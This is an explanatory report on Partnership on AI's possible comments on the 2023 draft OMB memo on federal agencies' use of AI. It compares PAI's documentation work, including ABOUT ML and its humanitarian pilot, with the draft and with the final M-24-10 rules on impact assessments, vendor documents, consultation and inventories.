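# Partnership on AI's comments on the 2023 draft OMB memo on federal agencies' use of AI

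## The draft memo and the request for comments, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets binding management policy for US federal agencies, released a draft memorandum and invited the public to comment. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out how agencies should adopt AI and how they should govern and control their own use of it. The comments attributed to Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, were part of this consultation. OMB issued the final version, known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

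The memo covered AI systems that federal agencies build, buy or run, but not the rules they write for private companies. Federal use has grown quickly since then, from 1,757 reported uses for 2024 to 3,611 for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

### Why the memo could bind agencies

OMB has long had statutory authority to set government-wide policy on information technology. Congress added two instructions specific to AI, both now in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director* section. The AI in Government Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, required OMB's director to send every agency head a memorandum on acquiring and using AI, removing barriers to its use and preventing discriminatory effects. The memorandum was due within 270 days and a draft for public comment within 180, by late June 2021, but OMB released the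 draft more than two years late.

The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 gave OMB a year to develop a way to ensure that AI contracts follow the memorandum and protect privacy, civil rights and government data. It also required OMB to have each agency keep an inventory of its current and planned AI uses and publish it as far as the law allows.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order set the timetable by giving OMB 150 days to issue guidance, and OMB used all of them. It also fixed much of the content in advance. The guidance had to provide for a Chief AI Officer in each agency, minimum risk practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety, and a list of uses presumed to affect them. OMB also had to make recommendations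 on several topics, including "Documentation and oversight of procured AI". Commenters could therefore press for changes to the detail and strength of the provisions, but they were not the reason the memo covered these subjects.

One commenter doubted that OMB could order an agency to stop using a non-compliant system. OMB cited AI statutes and its older authority over information policy in its response to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Other commenters wanted OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, so enforcement relied on its ordinary oversight of agencies.

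### What the draft required

The first of the draft's three main parts covered governance. Each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would coordinate its use of AI, promote innovation and manage risk. The large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to convene an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. Every agency had to publish a compliance plan within 180 days and renew it every two years until 2036, unless it declared that it neither used nor expected to use covered AI.

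The part on innovation gave the same large agencies a year to publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible AI use. Most of the rest was advice to provide enough computing infrastructure, curate data, adapt cybersecurity approvals, hire and train staff, and look for safe uses of generative AI.

Risk management took up the largest part, and its strictest duties applied to two categories of AI:

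- **Rights-impacting AI** produces output that serves as a basis for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. A system that helps decide who receives government benefits is an example.
- **Safety-impacting AI** has the potential to meaningfully affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An example is a system that controls road traffic.

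OMB listed purposes for each category and presumed that an AI system belonged in the category if it was used to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of a listed purpose. A Chief AI Officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system only with a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

For AI in either category, agencies had to follow these minimum practices by 1 August 2024 or stop using the system until it complied:

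1. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose and expected benefit, its risks, and the quality of its data.
2. Test the system under conditions close to those of its real use.
3. Have officials who took no direct part in its development evaluate it.
4. Monitor it continuously, with a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications.
5. Mitigate new risks, and stop using the system if a risk is unacceptable and mitigation is impracticable.
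6. Train and assess the people who operate it.
7. Keep appropriate human consideration in decisions that pose a high risk to rights or safety.
8. Give public notice and plain-language documentation through the AI use case inventory.

Rights-impacting AI carried six more:

9. Take steps to ensure that the system advances equity, dignity and fairness, including tests for disparities between demographic groups.
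10. Consult affected groups and use their feedback.
11. Monitor for discrimination that emerges in use, and mitigate it.
12. Notify individuals when AI meaningfully influences decisions about them, such as a denial of benefits.
13. Offer human consideration and a possible remedy to people who contest the result.
14. Let people opt out in favour of a human alternative where practicable.

Agencies had to complete the first three practices, the ninth and the tenth before using a system, and continue the others for as long as it was in use.

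The practices did not apply to AI used solely for research and development, to evaluating a product before purchase, or to examining a system whose provider was the target of an enforcement action. An agency could ask OMB for a limited extension. Its Chief AI Officer could also waive one or more practices after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The waiver lasted as long as the system was in use, though significant changes in conditions called for a reassessment.

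### The baseline on documentation, vendors, consultation and disclosure

Four passages of the draft matter most for a comparison with PAI's positions and with the final memo.

The impact assessment was the central record. Agencies had to document where the data came from and whether that source was reliable, how good the data was, why it was relevant to the task, whether it covered the range of inputs the system might receive, and how they measured and limited errors in it. The independent evaluators worked from this assessment and the test results. When a significant modification made the documentation inaccurate, the agency had to update it.

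The language on vendors was weaker. In a part of the draft on what agencies "should" do, OMB recommended that they obtain "adequate documentation of procured AI", such as "model, data, and system cards". These cards are structured summaries of what a model, dataset or whole system is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. The impact assessment imposed a firmer duty. An agency that could not get access to the underlying data after a reasonable effort had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the provider. The draft thus made some vendor information compulsory for high-impact systems but left its format open. OMB left an interagency council to recommend, within 180 days of the final memo, what documentation the government should require from a vendor that wins an AI contract.

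The duty to consult affected groups applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to consult these groups, including underserved communities, on a system's design, development and use "to the extent practicable". User testing, public requests for comment, customer surveys and hearings all counted as consultation. If the feedback was negative, an agency had to consider not deploying the system or withdrawing it, but could still decide to use it.

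Each agency had to send OMB an AI use case inventory every year and post a public version. From 2024 the inventory would also give details of rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems, including their risks, how the agency managed those risks, and any extensions or waivers. The entry for each of these systems had to be "adequately detailed and generally accessible documentation of the system's functionality". The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the inventory, and other agencies could withhold protected information, such as sensitive law enforcement material.

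### The request for comments

The formal notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on 3 November under docket number OMB-2023-0020. OMB asked eight questions and set a deadline of 5 December for comments. The first five questions concerned the role of Chief AI Officers, models for governance bodies, responsible innovation, generative AI, and the lists of presumed high-impact uses.

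The remaining three questions bear directly on documentation. In question 6, OMB asked whether the minimum practices set an appropriate baseline for all agencies and all such uses of AI, and how to improve them. In question 7, it asked for materials or resources that would help agencies write the memo's requirements and recommendations into contracts. In question 8, it asked what information agencies should make public in their inventories. Respondents could skip questions or raise any other topic relevant to the memo.

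OMB counted 208 written submissions. It turned down a few requests for more time, saying that the comments it had received were numerous, varied and detailed. A small number of submissions never appeared on the public docket because they contained information unsuitable for posting, such as social security numbers, or because the commenters withdrew them.

Two of PAI's partners, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2023), filed their own comments on the closing day. Their submissions are not evidence of PAI's view. *Max Stier’s public comments on OMB’s “Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management”* (2023) uses "the Partnership" to mean the Partnership for Public Service, which is separate from PAI.

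### Partnership on AI

A group of technology companies launched Partnership on AI (PAI) in September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the new body did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". By 2023 it was taking a visible part in policy debates. *Meeting the Moment*, its annual report for that year, describes a roundtable with the US Department of Commerce, a new policy steering committee and a response to the Federal Election Commission on AI in campaign advertising. PAI's other work included ABOUT ML, a project on documenting machine learning systems.

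According to the same report, the partnership had 119 partner organisations in 17 countries: 19 from industry, 26 academic and 74 from civil society. OpenAI appears in the civil society group, alongside bodies such as the ACLU and UNICEF. Seven of the board's fourteen members came from Apple, Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Intel, Amazon and IBM, and another came from OpenAI. The number of partners grew to 128 in 2024 (Partnership on AI, 2025), and a further 13 joined the following year, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*.

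Industry's influence within PAI has been in dispute for years. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. Its resignation letter complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said Access Now had not found that PAI had changed member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools that enable mass surveillance, and it concluded that PAI, whose members held radically different views, could not adopt that position.

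PAI's executive director at the time, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that PAI had run programmes for only two years. Lyons pointed to some incremental changes by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a challenge to detect deepfakes, but declined to name the companies in other examples. On facial recognition, Lyons said PAI chose its issues case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

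*Transparency and Governance* sets out the rules PAI relies on to answer doubts about its independence. PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. PAI treats its main corporate funding as general support, which donors cannot tie to particular programmes, and directors do not decide the outcome of individual projects. These rules guard against direct instruction by a funder, but they do less to address Access Now's complaint, which was about PAI's influence over companies and did not allege that companies dictated its findings. The board's balance also depends on how directors are classified. In 2023 the numbers were equal only if OpenAI's representative was counted as a non-profit director.

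It is unclear from the partner count and the resignation letter how much industry shapes any given PAI position. PAI has at times taken a firm position on government use of AI. VentureBeat noted that it opposed the use of algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, which OMB later listed among the purposes presumed to be rights-impacting. VentureBeat also observed that PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to its policy papers. This matters for the OMB memo because PAI's partners include large technology vendors, and rules on documentation for procured AI would apply to such companies.

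## What is on record of PAI's comments, and its guidance on documentation

The text of PAI's comments on the draft memo has not been found, so no particular recommendation can be attributed to them. Before and soon after OMB's request, PAI published work on documentation, risk management and consultation that shows what it thought about several subjects in the draft. But PAI wrote this work for other audiences, and its comments to OMB may have raised different points.

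### The state of the record

PAI lists its policy submissions on three pages of its website: the policy section of its blog, its index of submissions by topic, and its index by type of content. None has an entry for OMB. The table lists the submissions to US agencies between June 2023 and June 2024, with the date each page gives for them.

| Agency | Subject | Policy blog | Topic index | Content index |
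|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) | AI accountability policy | 12 June 2023 | Not listed | 1 June 2023 |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) | AI in campaign advertising | 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 16 October 2023 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Request for information on AI | 7 February 2024 | 7 February 2024 | Not listed |
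| NTIA | Open foundation models | 27 March 2024 | 27 March 2024 | Not listed |
| US Agency for International Development | Global AI research agenda | 11 April 2024 | 11 April 2024 | 4 April 2024 |
| NIST | Risks of synthetic content | 3 June 2024 | 3 June 2024 | 6 June 2024 |

The policy blog, the fullest of the three, has no entries between 1 November 2023 and 7 February 2024, a period that includes all of OMB's comment period. The other two pages are less reliable, as each omits at least one PAI submission and the content index wrongly names the Federal Trade Commission as the recipient of the FEC response. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that PAI filed nothing.

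The same goes for Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), which mentions "responses to US government agencies' calls for expert testimony" without naming OMB. Its monthly timeline includes the FEC response but omits the June response to NTIA. PAI had been answering federal requests since at least 2021, when it responded to NIST about the agency's planned framework for managing AI risk, so a filing to OMB would also have been consistent with its past practice.

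The similar name of the Partnership for Public Service adds to the uncertainty, because a reference to "the Partnership's comments" could easily mean the ones it submitted on 6 December 2023.

Four PAI partners (the Center for Democracy and Technology, the ACLU, Data & Society and Upturn), but not PAI itself, were among nine civil society groups that also jointly asked for changes to the memo. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024) summarises their requests, including a clear statement that the memo covered law enforcement and immigration agencies, so that those agencies could not abuse its exceptions for national security systems and sensitive law enforcement information. In its March 2024 response to NTIA, Partnership on AI (2024) described itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation, and said that the response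 was not intended to reflect the view of any particular partner.

### ABOUT ML

The name of PAI's documentation project, ABOUT ML, stands for "Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles". *ABOUT ML* (Raji, 2019) presented the project as a way to put transparency into practice and to work towards standard documentation for machine learning systems.

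Raji pointed to engineering practice at IBM, Microsoft and Google as signs of a shift towards documentation. Two especially influential formats from those years were datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses, and model cards, which OMB's draft memo later recommended. Raji also cited credit laws, data protection laws and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the paper classed as a government procurement process. Public purchasing was therefore part of the case for ABOUT ML four years before OMB asked how agencies should document the AI they buy.

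PAI later published a reference document with instructions for applying it, and a library of resources. It then ran pilots with organisations that wanted to improve their documentation.

Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* gives two reasons for documenting a system throughout its development and deployment. Documentation helps practitioners anticipate problems, and it creates records that make the system transparent to others. A team that has to write down why it chose a dataset may notice that the choice was poor, while an outsider who reads the finished document learns only what the team decided to include.

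That difference matters when an agency buys a system. The vendor can give the agency a completed model card as a record, but any benefit from writing it has already gone to the vendor's staff. Under the draft memo, agency officials would have done comparable thinking themselves when they completed the impact assessment. This is one reason a vendor's card could inform that assessment but not replace it.

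### The pilot with the UN humanitarian office

One of the pilots took place at the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA). Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (18 January 2023) reports the results. The Centre runs a peer review scheme for predictive models used in humanitarian work, a field that had no established standard for documenting or assessing them.

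An organisation, called the client in the scheme, submits a model that is either fully developed or at an exploratory stage. Clients have included the Danish Refugee Council. A moderator at the Centre provides a model card template and finds volunteer reviewers with suitable skills, some to examine the model's technical quality and others its ethics. Besides the model card, the documents include an implementation plan, a model evaluation matrix, an ethical matrix and a model report. The Centre intends them for people affected by crises as well as for organisations that might use the models.

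PAI rated the Centre's documentation as "mature" at the start, so the pilot was an attempt to improve a working scheme. Over four workshops, participants mapped what clients, moderators and reviewers do, what motivates them and what hinders them.

The process was a burden for all three groups. Clients could find the model card "tedious" and slow to complete, particularly when one organisation had built the model and another was deploying it. Moderators had to coordinate many people and found it awkward to set deadlines for volunteers. Reviewers worked in their spare time and could be unsure how much to do, including whether to run the model's code. Those used to academic papers could find the model card hard to read.

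More seriously, the Centre depended on clients for its information. A client might leave out facts that reflected badly on it, or describe an idealised process to avoid bad publicity and attract funding. Reviewers saw only what the client had submitted, so they had little to check it against. PAI concluded that part of the moderator's job was to get the missing information and "pry if needed". Even after a critical review, clients did not have to change anything.

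Partnership on AI also surveyed participants about the benefits of their documentation work. All three people who answered before the pilot thought it helped them pass on knowledge, work together and earn users' trust. Two of the three thought it improved traceability and made a model's results easier to understand. All four who answered midway through chose the same three benefits as the first group had unanimously chosen. Finding gaps in fairness and bias was still among the least-chosen answers, selected by half of the respondents.

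This evidence is thin, because three or four people reported their impressions and the survey did not measure whether any model had improved. Many of the barriers came from an exercise in which participants imagined other people's views, and PAI mostly worded them as things that clients or reviewers "might" feel. The complaint that reviewers could not see what effect their reviews had has firmer support, because reviewers said so in surveys.

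The report's account of its method describes a startup with six team members preparing to launch a product, but the same report lists OCHA as an organisation of more than 1,000 people, founded in 1991. The passage may belong to another pilot, so its details, such as a weekly online diary for participants, are not reliable evidence of what happened at OCHA.

Most suggestions from the workshops were about the review process around the documents. Participants wanted reviews to start earlier, while clients were still developing their models and could act on the advice. They proposed a one-page introduction, a glossary, a public archive of past reviews and a lighter procedure. They also considered giving clients a tougher message, that using models in humanitarian work without review was irresponsible.

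### Guidance for foundation model providers

ABOUT ML dealt with machine learning systems in general. In October 2023, shortly before OMB released the draft memo, PAI launched its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment. Foundation models are trained on large datasets to perform many tasks, and other developers build applications on them. The guidance is a set of voluntary practices for organisations that train these models.

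PAI explained the approach in its March 2024 response to NTIA, which it posted the day before OMB issued the final memo. According to Partnership on AI, the guidance has 22 recommendations, covering a model's life from research and development to monitoring after release and eventual decommissioning. The set that applies to a given model depends on two attributes:

- **Capability:** specialised narrow-purpose models, advanced narrow and general-purpose models, or "paradigm-shifting" frontier models.
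- **Release type:** open access, restricted access through an interface or hosted service, closed development, or research release.

PAI's recommendations are more extensive for models that are more capable or more widely available. A provider decides whether a model belongs in the frontier class by considering whether it is significantly more capable than the current state of the art, uses far more computing resources, shows signs of self-learning beyond existing AI, or can act directly in the real world. PAI advised providers of frontier models to begin with staged releases and restricted access, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. Open access might become viable later if safeguards proved adequate.

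PAI applied the same principle of proportionality to government policy. It told NTIA that all foundation models need some risk mitigation, but that the government should not restrict their deployment or use unless the best available evidence showed this to be necessary and proportionate. PAI said that special restrictions on open models would also have to be justified by a risk that closed models did not pose, or posed to a lesser degree. It acknowledged that open models could create such a risk because a provider cannot take back released weights and it is hard to monitor what people do with them.

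PAI took a middle position between voluntary practice and regulation. It urged NTIA to promote voluntary frameworks such as PAI's own, and to consider what they already achieved when weighing new rules. It said it had not designed the guidance to replace regulation. It saw voluntary frameworks as a benchmark that could be set while governments worked out their policies.

These positions do not translate directly into advice on the draft memo, because PAI graded models by capability and how providers release them, while OMB graded AI by how agencies use it. A simple model that scores applications for government benefits would fall into PAI's lowest class of capability, but OMB would presume it to be rights-impacting and apply the strictest duties. A frontier model that tidies up internal meeting notes could fall into PAI's highest class without being subject to those duties. The two schemes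 can operate together, since providers control a model's release and agencies control its use. But PAI's preference for proportionate rules does not show whether it thought OMB's minimum practices were too strict, too lax or about right.

### Procurement, consultation and demographic data

Some of PAI's other work in 2023 was closer to the practical problems agencies would face. OMB had asked for materials to help agencies write the memo's requirements into contracts. In November 2023, PAI published *AI Adoption for Newsrooms: A 10-Step Guide*, which it described as a roadmap for identifying, procuring and using AI tools. It had invited public comment on a version in August. Newsrooms have different duties from federal agencies, but the guide shows that PAI had looked at AI from the buyer's side as well as the developer's.

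PAI also favoured broad consultation. It launched a Global Task Force for Inclusive AI in June 2023 and argued that developers should deliberately include diverse stakeholders and the wider public. Its March 2024 response first recommended that NTIA consult civil society, academia and industry, and give them all an equal opportunity to contribute. That recommendation was about how an agency makes policy, whereas the draft memo more narrowly required agencies to consult the people a particular system would affect.

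The draft's requirement to test for disparities between demographic groups raised another difficulty, because such tests often need sensitive personal data. In December 2023, PAI and Apple, one of its founding partners, published a white paper on this problem, *Eyes Off My Data*. It examines whether two privacy techniques could support fairer algorithmic decisions: federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to conceal individuals. Agencies would face the same trade-off between testing for discrimination and avoiding new stores of personal data.

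### The case for and against documentation

The main objection to documentation requirements is that they take a lot of effort and may change nothing. An organisation can fill in every field of a model card and still deploy the same flawed system. PAI's own work on the OCHA pilot gives this objection some support, since clients found the card laborious, had reasons to leave out bad news and were free to ignore the reviewers.

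PAI answers that writing the documents can itself expose problems while there is still time to fix them. The pilot only partly supports this, because respondents were much surer that documentation helped them communicate than that it helped them find bias. Better communication still helps an agency, whose officials may run a system they had no part in choosing, but it is a smaller benefit than catching discrimination before a system goes into use.

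PAI made a related argument about voluntary safeguards in its March 2024 response, which discussed a case study of harmful synthetic media made with open models around elections. PAI accepted that measures relying solely on "good actors" have limits, but considered them worth having because they create friction and slow the spread of harm. This argument fits documentation less well, because friction helps when it obstructs someone who intends harm, whereas the work of filling in a model card falls most heavily on the organisations that take it seriously.

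A better reply to the objection is to attach consequences to the documents. In the OCHA scheme, the client described its own model and decided how to respond to criticism. The draft memo's minimum practices would have given agencies more information than a vendor's account, and in most cases agencies would have had to stop using a system that fell short of them. Under those conditions, documentation gives evaluators something to check and officials a basis for refusing a system, though it also adds paperwork for small agencies and vendors.

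Documents written before release also cannot record what happens afterwards. PAI later addressed this in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, which recommended that policymakers draw up blueprints for national bodies or functions to monitor models after deployment. It also called for research into how to collect information about the effects of open models, which is difficult because so many separate organisations deploy them.

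## The final memo compared with the draft and with PAI's positions

M-24-10 kept the draft's main documentation duties and changed many of their details. Agencies using rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI had to record more about its data and publicly justify waivers. OMB also gave agencies fuller advice on what to ask of vendors. But it dropped a planned list of documents that the government should require from AI contractors, and it narrowed the definitions that determined which systems were subject to the strictest duties.

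The text of PAI's comments is missing, so its position has to be inferred from its other published work. The most relevant is its ABOUT ML project. The project's overview, *Section 1*, lists data, algorithms, performance and maintenance requirements among the things to document. The *ABOUT ML Reference Document* refers to accountability to customers, civil society, policymakers and people affected by a system they do not use.

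The table sets these positions, and PAI's wider work on consultation, beside OMB's draft and OMB's final text.

| Subject | PAI's published position | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document a system throughout its life | Must cover purpose, benefit, risks and data | Same, with advice to update it periodically | Already in the draft |
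| Data documentation | Record what data a system uses, who created it and why | Must cover provenance, quality, relevance, breadth, source reliability and errors | Adds collection, preparation, representativeness and gaps; drops separate entries on reliability and errors | Already in the draft, mostly expanded |
| Vendor disclosure | Accountability to customers | Should obtain adequate documentation, such as model cards; council to list documents to require | Should also obtain known limitations, intended uses and data provenance; no council list | Advice added, planned list absent |
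| Consultation | Include diverse stakeholders and the wider public | Must consult affected groups "to the extent practicable" | Must consult affected communities, and seek public feedback where appropriate | Already in the draft, strengthened |
| Response to negative feedback | None found | Must consider not using the system | Should not use it if the agency finds more harm than good | Partly weakened |
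| Inventory | Accountability to affected people; no position on federal inventories found | Yearly public list, with risks, extensions and waivers for high-impact AI | Plain-language entries, aggregate figures for unlisted uses, separate public summary of waivers | Already in the draft, mostly expanded |
| Deadline for minimum practices | None found | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | Weakened by four months |

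### Data and vendor documents

The largest additions to the impact assessment concerned data. The final memo required agencies to describe how the data was collected and prepared, and how they or the vendor had dealt with gaps. It also required them to address representativeness for both categories of AI, whereas the draft had only advised agencies to use representative data, and only in rights-impacting systems. The final memo no longer listed the reliability of the source or the measurement of errors, including those from training a model on AI-generated data, as separate items, though agencies could still cover both under data quality.

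Commenters disagreed about how much data documentation OMB should require. Some argued that fully documenting training data was infeasible for models trained on hundreds of gigabytes, and that it could expose trade secrets. They proposed requiring only summaries of how robust and suitable the data was, or documentation only of data the agency itself supplied, for example to fine-tune a vendor's model. Others wanted additional documentation, such as licence details and records of how vendors processed and stored the data.

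OMB kept vendors' data within the requirement because research had shown that flawed training data affects how a system performs. In response to the concern about feasibility, OMB clarified that it read "sufficient descriptive information", a phrase already in the draft, as allowing detailed summaries. But the final text required more description than the draft had.

OMB also closed a gap in the testing requirement by making agencies without access to a vendor's source code, model or data test the system by other means. An agency could send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. Only the first method gives the agency its own evidence, because the vendor still runs the test in the second. Either method leaves the agency better placed than the reviewers in PAI's humanitarian pilot, who had little to check a client's account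 against.

The final memo expanded the advice on vendor documents from one item to three. It advised agencies to obtain documentation of a system's capabilities, again citing model, data and system cards as examples; documentation of its known limitations and intended uses; and information on the provenance of its training data. For generative AI, OMB also encouraged agencies to require the results of internal or external testing. All of this remained advice, and the binding requirement was still in the impact assessment.

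The clearest loss from the draft is the list of documents to require from vendors. In the draft, OMB told an interagency council to draw up this list and to consider what vendors would need to supply for agencies to meet the minimum practices. M-24-10 does not include this task. In its response, OMB wrote that the memo did not require specific contract terms and that a separate action on procurement would follow, as the law required. OMB thus explained the absence of contract language but did not mention the list.

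PAI's later work suggests that it would have been interested in such a list. In June 2024, Partnership on AI (2024) argued that standard approaches to documenting models, training data and effects on society would advance transparency and accountability. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) analysed how well the documentation requirements of eight policy frameworks fit together. Both came out after the final memo, so they show how PAI's thinking developed but can't establish what it told OMB in 2023.

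### Consultation and the reach of the rules

For rights-impacting AI, OMB removed the words "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult. It also required agencies to ask for views on how they were carrying out the minimum practices, including any opt-out procedure. A public hearing that covered only how well a system works would not have met this requirement.

The final memo gave affected people a firmer right to be heard but no more control over the outcome. OMB made allowances for fraud prevention and law enforcement, where an agency could not reasonably consult the person under investigation, and suggested consulting a representative group instead. The draft had required agencies to consider withdrawing a system after negative feedback, but the final memo let them judge whether the system would do more harm than good. OMB described this as a clarification that negative feedback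 alone did not require agencies to stop using a system.

The changes to the definitions may have mattered more than any of these edits. In the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with significant effects. M-24-10 required the output to serve as "a principal basis" for such a decision, and the decision to concern a specific individual or entity. The test for the lists of presumed uses also changed from whether AI would "meaningfully influence" an outcome to whether it would "significantly influence" it.

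A score that an official reads alongside a long case file could easily be a basis for the official's decision without being a principal one. Under the final wording, the agency might conclude that the system fell outside the category and so needed no impact assessment. Some commenters had complained that the draft's definitions covered innocuous uses, and OMB adjusted them partly in response, but it also added to the lists of presumed uses.

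### What OMB accepted and refused

OMB describes several concessions in its response to the comments. Some commenters had asked for waivers to be published, reviewed periodically or limited in time, and others wanted them abolished. OMB required each agency to certify every year that its waivers were still valid and to publish a summary of each one with its justification, as far as law and policy allowed. The same rule covered decisions that a system presumed to be high-impact was not in fact high-impact. Chief AI Officers could not delegate either kind of decision. But OMB set no time limit, so a waiver could last indefinitely if the officer kept certifying it.

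The draft had offered extensions for a "limited and defined duration". The final memo, M-24-10, capped them at one year with no renewal, but it no longer listed them among the details that agencies had to report in their inventories.

The final memo added a requirement that agencies share custom-developed AI code in active use, including models and their weights (the numerical values a model learns in training), and release it as open source. Agencies could withhold code if the law or a contract prevented its release, or if release would create an identifiable risk to security, privacy, public safety or the agency's own work. The contract exception depended largely on the terms of purchase, and OMB encouraged but did not require agencies to buy custom code on terms that allowed its release.

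Many commenters also wanted agencies to apply the rules consistently, so that a vendor could fill in one form and use it everywhere. In response, OMB gave an interagency council the job of promoting shared templates and formats. It refused to run the process through FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services, because the risks of AI depend on its use. OMB gave the example of a system that summarises text, which would need very different testing for news articles than for applications for veterans' benefits. For the same reason, agencies have cause to be cautious about standard vendor documents, which a shared format can make easier to compare but which cannot show how a product will perform in an agency's own programme.

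OMB rejected one of the larger proposals, a tiered structure of high, limited and low risk similar to the European Union's AI Act. It called its own method "more streamlined" because it had already identified uses that met a presumptive high-risk threshold, and it gave little further argument. The rejection does not directly concern PAI's guidance for foundation models, which did not classify government uses.

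OMB also rejected a uniform, stricter rule for notifying people before agencies used high-impact AI. It considered a single rule impractical because government decisions vary so much, and noted that other laws on notice would still apply. The draft required agencies, where practicable, to notify people after AI meaningfully influenced a decision about them. M-24-10 dropped "where practicable" but required this notice only for adverse decisions and actions.

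Of the requests OMB refused, the closest to PAI's field concerned publication. Some commenters wanted agencies to publish their AI documentation, including source code, training data and explanations in both technical and plain language, and to invite comment on it. Others wanted a stricter inventory that left agencies less discretion. OMB answered that existing laws and policies limited the release of material such as classified information, personal data and sensitive law enforcement records, and that new rules could cause conflict or confusion.

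This is a good reason for exceptions but a weaker one for having no general duty to publish. OMB required public summaries of waivers "to the extent consistent with law and governmentwide policy", and it could have attached the same condition to impact assessments. Instead, agencies did not have to publish much of what they were required to write.

### Why a match does not show influence

The draft memo already recommended model cards, required records of where data came from, and expected agencies to revisit their documentation as systems changed. M-24-10 includes all three, so these provisions did not originate in PAI's comments on the draft, although they resemble PAI's work.

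A match between a comment and the final memo can be misleading, as other organisations' filings show. CDT welcomed the draft's requirement for impact assessments, and the final memo also required them. Data & Society's comment, as described in *Response to OMB’s Artificial Intelligence Draft Memorandum* (Friedler and Chen, 2023), applauded the draft's steps towards accountability and encouraged OMB to keep them. Such support may help a provision survive, particularly if others are attacking it. But the comment and the final text would agree just as closely if OMB had never considered removing the provision.

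A change made after the consultation is better evidence of influence, though it does not show who caused the change. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked OMB on 5 December 2023 to clarify the exemptions from the public inventory and to oversee their use. The draft required only the Department of Defense to give OMB aggregate figures on uses it did not list individually. The final memo, M-24-10, required agencies generally to report and release such figures, including how many of the unlisted uses affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the minimum practices.

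That partly meets the Brennan Center's request. Yet OMB's response does not connect the change to any comment, and its discussion of the inventory mentions only requests that OMB refused. The response refers to "some commenters" or "many commenters" without naming them. Some requests also came from several groups. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024) sets out shared requests, citing submissions by the ACLU, Data & Society, the Center for American Progress and CDT itself. If PAI had asked for the same things, its contribution would be impossible to separate from theirs on this evidence.

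A stronger case that PAI influenced the final memo would need a specific proposal in PAI's comments that was missing from the draft, that few others made, and that OMB then adopted. Similarly, OMB's decision to drop the vendor document list counts as a defeat for PAI only if PAI asked OMB to keep it.

### An example: screening claims for benefits

Suppose a federal agency buys a model to screen claims for disability benefits. The vendor trained it on ten years of past decisions. The model scores each claim, and officials refuse most low-scoring claims without a fuller review. OMB presumed AI to be rights-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced decisions on eligibility for critical government services, so the agency would have to follow both sets of minimum practices.

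ABOUT ML would start with the vendor's choices. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* suggests questions for every phase from design to maintenance, beginning with why a dataset exists, who created it and on whose behalf. These questions matter here because the records show what officials decided, which may differ from what claimants were entitled to. If officials had wrongly refused people with a particular condition, the model could learn to repeat the mistake. The vendor would also document the algorithm, its performance and the maintenance it needs.

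Some of this work would also fall to the agency. Partnership on AI encourages both developers and deployers to study its detailed suggestions and look for gaps in their understanding of data and model documentation, and an agency that runs a purchased model is a deployer.

Under M-24-10, the agency would have to produce its own impact assessment, weighing the expected benefit, such as shorter waiting times, against the ways the system could fail and the people it could harm. OMB also advised that the outcome a model learns to predict should be reliably measurable and represent the result the agency wants. Past refusals might not meet that standard. The agency would need results from realistic testing, a review by officials who had not helped develop the system, and an assessment of whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups. It would also have to document any use of data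 on protected characteristics, such as race or age.

The agency should obtain from the vendor a model card or similar documentation, a statement of known limitations and information on the training data's provenance. If the agency could not get the data itself after a reasonable effort, it would have to obtain a description good enough to complete the assessment. A vendor that had followed ABOUT ML would have most of this ready. Otherwise, the vendor could delay the purchase or leave the agency unable to finish the assessment.

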